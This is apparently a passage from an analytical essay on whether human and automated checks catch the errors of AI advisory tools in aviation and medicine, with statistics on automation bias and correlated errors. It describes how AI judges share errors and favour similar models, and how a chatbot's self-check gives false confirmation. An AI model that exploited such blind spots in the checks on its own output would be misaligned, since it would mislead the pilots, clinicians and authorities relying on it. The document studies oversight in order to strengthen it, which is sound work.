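But people can abandon a correct first answer. Stein reports that, across several studies, clinicians who consulted a computer changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. If the first answer is recorded, a hospital can at least count these changes. Answering first also uses up much of the time the tool would save, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones. A quicker version would be to have someone judge a random 5% of cases without seeing the tool's answer,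 and to look into any disagreement.

**Planted errors** can train people and measure how well they check. Stein reports that aviation gets better results by exposing people to deliberate automation failures than by only warning them that failures are possible, though automation bias remains. Stein also recommends blind tests during ordinary work to check whether reviewers are still alert. Little evidence so far shows that such tests make people who review AI output more careful, but the tests would reveal a decline in alertness. Someone must keep a secure list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss. The errors must also resemble the tool's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes.

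According to Stein, an experimental study from 2000 found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Requiring people to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. Teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. These findings fit the results for early-career nurses and suggest that naming one responsible checker may work better than collecting three signatures.

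Holding reviewers accountable could easily turn into the blame that Green describes. Reviewers can fairly be held responsible for a check if they have the information, time and authority to overrule the tool. The Detroit officers' position shows the result of holding reviewers responsible but not the people who chose a bad system.

**Practice without the tool** has only indirect support. Stein suggests that reviewers regularly do some of their work without AI, which might preserve their skills. Very experienced readers resisted false suggestions better in both the mammography and aneurysm studies, so it makes sense to protect the skills that experience brings. But these experiments compared people with different amounts of experience, and did not test whether practice sessions keep experienced people good at catching errors.

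People need **enough time** to catch the tool's errors, but time alone doesn't ensure that they will. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse all made people less likely to do the checks. However, the clinicians in the JAMA experiment followed biased predictions even without the time pressure of a real ward. Making the check easier may help more than allowing longer for it, since the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

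Telling people exactly what to check can also help them catch many more errors. In one experiment with medication checklists, a specific instruction to check the patient's identity raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points. For an AI tool, "compare each altitude in the answer with the AIRMET" is a much more specific instruction than "review the AI's output". But specific instructions only direct attention to errors that somebody has already thought of.

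### Assisted people may still do better

The sceptics' evidence shows that people miss many of a tool's errors, but not that they would be better off without the tool. If the tool is usually right and improves their decisions when it is, the gains may outweigh the harm from the errors they miss.

The JAMA results allow a rough calculation. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is biased,

average change in accuracy = (1 − p) × gain from accurate AI − p × loss from biased AI.

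| Share of cases with biased AI | Average change without explanations | Average change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.2 points | +3.7 points |
| 20% | +0.1 points | +1.7 points |
| 40% | −2.8 points | −1.0 points |

Clinicians benefit overall from the tool as long as fewer than about 20% of its predictions come from the biased model, or about 33% if the predictions come with explanations. These thresholds are not error rates, because an accurate model also makes some mistakes and a biased one is sometimes right. They depend on small differences between averages, so the true break-even points could be quite different. Still, clinicians who are poor at catching bad advice can benefit from a tool that seldom gives it.

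Other experiments have found gains from AI assistance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review published in May 2026, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with it. Highlighting the areas that influenced the AI did not significantly improve accuracy further. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain and gave their decisions before and after getting help from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other, according to Stein. Neither group made a second attempt without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

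The benefit is not automatic, however. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who used conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (September 2026) describes a vignette trial of this kind in which access to GPT-4 brought no significant improvement, although the model did well by itself. Doctors can evidently lose some of a tool's benefit by rejecting or not using its good advice. As models improve, this loss will become a larger share of the harm from human checks, and a rule that encourages people to overrule the tool more often could then make decisions worse.

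As with an update, a better average can hide worse results for one group. Suppose a hospital's AI improves accuracy by 3 percentage points for the 90% of patients under 80 and lowers it by 11 points for the rest. Overall accuracy rises by 1.6 points, but the oldest patients get much worse care. Clinicians might never notice, because nine in ten of their patients would be in the group the tool helps.

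### What to measure for a given tool

Comparing how often people make harmful mistakes with and without the tool would settle the question. The participants should be the people who will use the tool, with their normal workload. Researchers should assign cases at random, so that the cases handled with the tool aren't easier, and report results separately for groups in which the tool might do worse. They should also repeat the measurement after several months, since people may check less once they trust the tool. The Swedish breast-screening trial made this kind of comparison when it measured interval cancers.

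Such a trial is feasible when mistakes are fairly common. In the earlier example, people working from the approved source alone made 6 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a tool with a good check reduced this to 2. A trial would need about 3,900 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the harmful error happens once in 100,000 decisions, no single hospital or airline could run a large enough trial.

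An authority can estimate how many of the tool's errors will get past reviewers. Testing the tool on cases with known answers gives its error rate, and planting errors gives the share that reviewers catch. Suppose the tool is wrong in 4 of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. About 0.8 errors per 1,000 cases should get through. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 69% and 91%, so the number getting through could be roughly 0.4 to 1.2. The authority would compare this with how often people make the same kind of error without the tool.

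Green would bar government agencies from adopting an algorithm until they produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The same rule would suit advisory tools in safety-critical work. The maker of an app that summarises notams, for example, could have pilots plan flights in a simulator, leave a runway closure out of some summaries, and count how many pilots find it in the original notices before they land.

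## Whether the confirming source is independent

A pilot who opens every original notice can still be misled if the original is wrong too. A cross-check reveals a tool's error only when the confirming source gives a different answer. If two sources tend to be wrong in the same cases, their agreement may be little better evidence than one source alone.

### How often both sources are wrong

Let p be the tool's error rate, q the confirming source's error rate, and r the correlation between their errors. If an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, r is 0. It rises towards 1 as the errors coincide. Then

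probability that both are wrong = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

The first term is how often both would be wrong by chance alone, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose the tool is wrong 2% of the time and the source 1%. The first term is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The square root is about 0.0139, so a correlation of 0.2 adds 0.0028, and the tool and the source are both wrong about once in 335 uses.

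| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Errors the source shares, out of the tool's 20 in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,100 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 335 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 140 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 100 | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the tool's errors and the source's makes joint errors 15 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. With these error rates, the correlation cannot go much above 0.7, because at that point nearly every error in the source coincides with one in the tool.

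A joint error gets past the check only if both wrong answers support the same wrong decision. Suppose the ice begins at 6,000 feet and a pilot plans to fly at 7,000. If the chatbot reports clear air below 9,000 feet and the forecast shows it below 8,000, both permit the flight. If the forecast instead puts the ice at 4,000 feet, it is also wrong, but its conflict with the chatbot alerts the pilot. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers match, so the formula gives the share of uses in which the check can't reveal the error. On other questions, it gives an upper limit on that share.

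### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. The usual calculation of the benefits of this method, called N-version programming, assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

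Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with a well-tested reference program. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 127 shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

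Some pairs were much worse. Version 8 failed 323 times, and version 20, written at the other university, also failed in all 323 cases. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would probably never have failed on the same case. Version 20 was right 99.9% of the time, but it would have been useless for confirming version 8.

Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry or computer arithmetic. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson also suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. That alone can create a correlation. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each of two programs fails at random on 10% of the hard cases and never on the others. Each program is wrong 1% of the time, so if their errors were independent,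 both would be wrong in one case in 10,000, but they are actually both wrong in one in 1,000.

Most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. But Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found a similar result when they gave the original specification to AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The shared failures occurred across different agents and programming languages.

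### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, which offered more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are tempting to anyone. More worryingly, models with higher accuracy made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

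A study of newer models supports this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express the loss of information, Hossain and colleagues convert a group of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

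equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For the three models, this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. By this measure, consulting all three provides less information than consulting two independent judges.

The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because models that all gave the right answer would appear to share an error wherever the reference answer was wrong. Questions about which response is better are also more open to dispute than the altitude in a forecast.

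Taking a majority vote among models doesn't necessarily correct errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

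Some measures of correlation overstate the risk that two sources will be wrong together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies estimated the chances of 568 events, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But if two forecasters both sensibly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both miss by the same amount, though neither made a mistake. An authority should not use such a figure in the formula for joint error.

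### How a check loses its independence

**Two displays can draw on one radar network.** A pilot may have one screen fed by the FAA's free weather broadcast and another by a paid satellite service. The FAA's *Use of Flight Deck Displays of Digital Weather and Aeronautical Information* (2024) warns that some commercial vendors repackage data from the National Weather Service, whose radar coverage has gaps, especially in the western states. If both screens depend on that network, a storm in a gap will be missing from both. Both screens may also be out of date at the same time. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2012), warned that with either type of service, the oldest radar data in an image can in extreme cases be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age shown in the cockpit. The aircraft's own weather radar is a better check because it makes its own measurements.

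**A model can learn from the source that is supposed to confirm it.** ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, trained its AI model AIFS on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and then on the centre's own operational analyses (*MAUSAM*, 2025). An analysis estimates the current state of the atmosphere and is the starting point for a forecast. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) note in *HealDA* that almost all AI weather models still start from analyses made by conventional systems, and that forecast errors roughly double each day. If the analysis misses a band of moist air, the AI forecast and the conventional one can start with the same mistake.

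AI and conventional forecasts do differ in other ways. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) found that the daily error sizes of an AI model and ECMWF's conventional model had a correlation of 0.54, and that both models forecast the weather over Europe badly on the same February day. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) found that AI models also failed in some of the cases where the conventional model did worst, but did well in others. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes using an AI model trained on ERA5 to find faulty temperatures in ERA5. This presumably worked because a few bad entries did not fit the pattern the model had learned from the rest.

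The icing chatbot may depend on its confirming source even more directly. ForeFlight's connector supplies it with forecasts, so its answer may come from the same AIRMET that the pilot then opens. Opening the AIRMET will show whether the chatbot misread it, but not whether the forecasters were wrong about the ice, so agreement between the two gives the pilot no reason to feel more confident about the weather.

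**A second AI may share the first one's errors.** Two apps from different companies may use the same underlying model. Using a different type of model may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised grading models and general language models tended to be wrong in the same places. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. An authority that uses AI to grade a tool's test answers could therefore underestimate the tool's error rate. If the tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers and the grader shares 8 of them, the grader will report only 12.

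**The "official" page may be another output of the tool.** If a pilot asks the chatbot to check its answer against the AIRMET and it replies that the two match, the pilot still hasn't seen the AIRMET. The same problem arises when a browser displays an AI summary above the official page and the summary comes from the same model. To get independent confirmation, the pilot must read the original text or have ordinary software compare the altitudes.

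### A test an authority could apply

An authority could ask four questions about a proposed confirming source.

1. **Does it use different data?** The applicant should trace both sources back to their original measurements, because two brand names may conceal one radar. Shared instructions matter too. Ron and colleagues traced some of the failures in their experiment to an ambiguity in the specification that every agent received.
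2. **Does it use a different method?** The aim is to find a source for which the tool's difficult cases are easy. Two language models that read the same forecast may struggle with the same abbreviation, whereas a program that reads the coded data does not have to interpret it.
3. **Does a different organisation run it?** Separate organisations are less likely to share staff, assumptions or an interest in getting the tool approved. But this is weak evidence by itself. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from one company.
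4. **Did it reach its result without sight of the tool's output?** People who have seen the tool's answer may lean towards it, and so may a second AI that receives the answer in its prompt. Time-stamped records can show which result came first.

The table applies the questions to some of the checks a pilot might use.

| Tool and confirming source | Different data? | Different method? | Different organisation? | Result reached separately? | What the check can reveal |
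|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the official forecast; the forecast itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | A misreading, but not a wrong forecast |
| Two cockpit displays of one radar network | No | Mostly no | Often | Yes | A fault in one display or data link |
| Two chatbots given the same forecast | No | Mostly no | Perhaps | Only if neither sees the other's answer | Some misreadings |
| AI forecast and conventional forecast from one analysis | Partly | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Errors that arise after the starting point |
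| Radar broadcast and the aircraft's own radar | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Old data and gaps in coverage |
| Chatbot and its own summary of the official page | No | No | No | No | Little except inconsistency |

A source does not have to pass all four questions. The authority should first decide which errors the check has to catch, then require the source to differ from the tool in the ways that would reveal them. The original forecast is enough to catch a misread forecast, but to catch a wrong one the pilot needs new measurements, such as a recent report from another aircraft.

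Nuclear regulators already assess control systems in a similar way. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides reviewers in judging whether a digital system has enough diversity to withstand a hidden design defect that could disable several parts at once. *Diversity Strategies to Mitigate Postulated Common Cause Failure Vulnerabilities*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, treats diversity as a combination of attributes, each with its own criteria. For AI, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, suggests separate teams for development and testing. It also expects many systems to need a layer of fixed rules that keeps the AI within safe limits. Such a layer can work very differently from the AI.

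The authority would have to repeat the test from time to time. If official forecasters began relying on the same AI model as the tool, the check would lose much of its independence even though the rule requiring it had not changed.

### What partial independence is worth

A source that shares some of the tool's errors can still catch the others. Knight and Leveson said that their result did not mean N-version programming should never be used. In the repeat with AI agents, single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million cases, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two members of a group could outvote it. The worst groups failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct an error that most of the group shares.

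In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, the figure was 24%. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, so a check may be weakest in the cases where people most need it.

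An authority can estimate the value of a particular check if it has records of what the tool and the source each said and what turned out to be true. Suppose it has 10,000 yes-or-no cases:

| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 9,730 | 70 |
| **Tool wrong** | 170 | 30 |

The tool was wrong 200 times and the source 100 times, so independence predicts 200 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 2 joint errors. There were 30. Rearranging the formula for joint error gives the correlation:

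r = (0.0030 − 0.0002) ÷ 0.0139 ≈ 0.2.

The source disagreed with the tool in 170 of the tool's 200 errors, so the check can catch at most 85% of them. People will also overlook some disagreements. If they notice and act on 90% of them, the check catches 153 errors, or about 77%.

The records can also be used to check whether the tool improves on the source alone. If the source always overrides the tool, as it did under the old icing rule, the tool prevents none of the source's 100 errors. If people instead investigate all 240 disagreements and resolve every one correctly, only the 30 joint errors remain. A partly independent tool could therefore remove up to 70% of the source's errors. Where there is no time to investigate, a disagreement can trigger a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed.

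Records of disagreements are not enough, because the joint errors are among the 9,760 cases in which the tool and the source agreed. A random sample of 500 of those cases would contain only one or two joint errors. The authority could find more by also sampling difficult cases and collecting reports of harm, such as pilots meeting ice where the tool and the source both showed clear air.

Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If 1,000 cases contain no joint error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the earlier approximation, the rate that a correlation of 0.2 would produce here.

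Records cannot show whether two systems fail independently when their errors are very rare. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for assuming it are too weak. Suppose two systems each fail once in 100,000 uses. If they are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion uses. With a correlation of just 0.001, which is far too small to measure in practice, they fail together about once in 100 million uses, or 100 times as often. An authority should therefore not accept a safety case that simply multiplies two small error rates.
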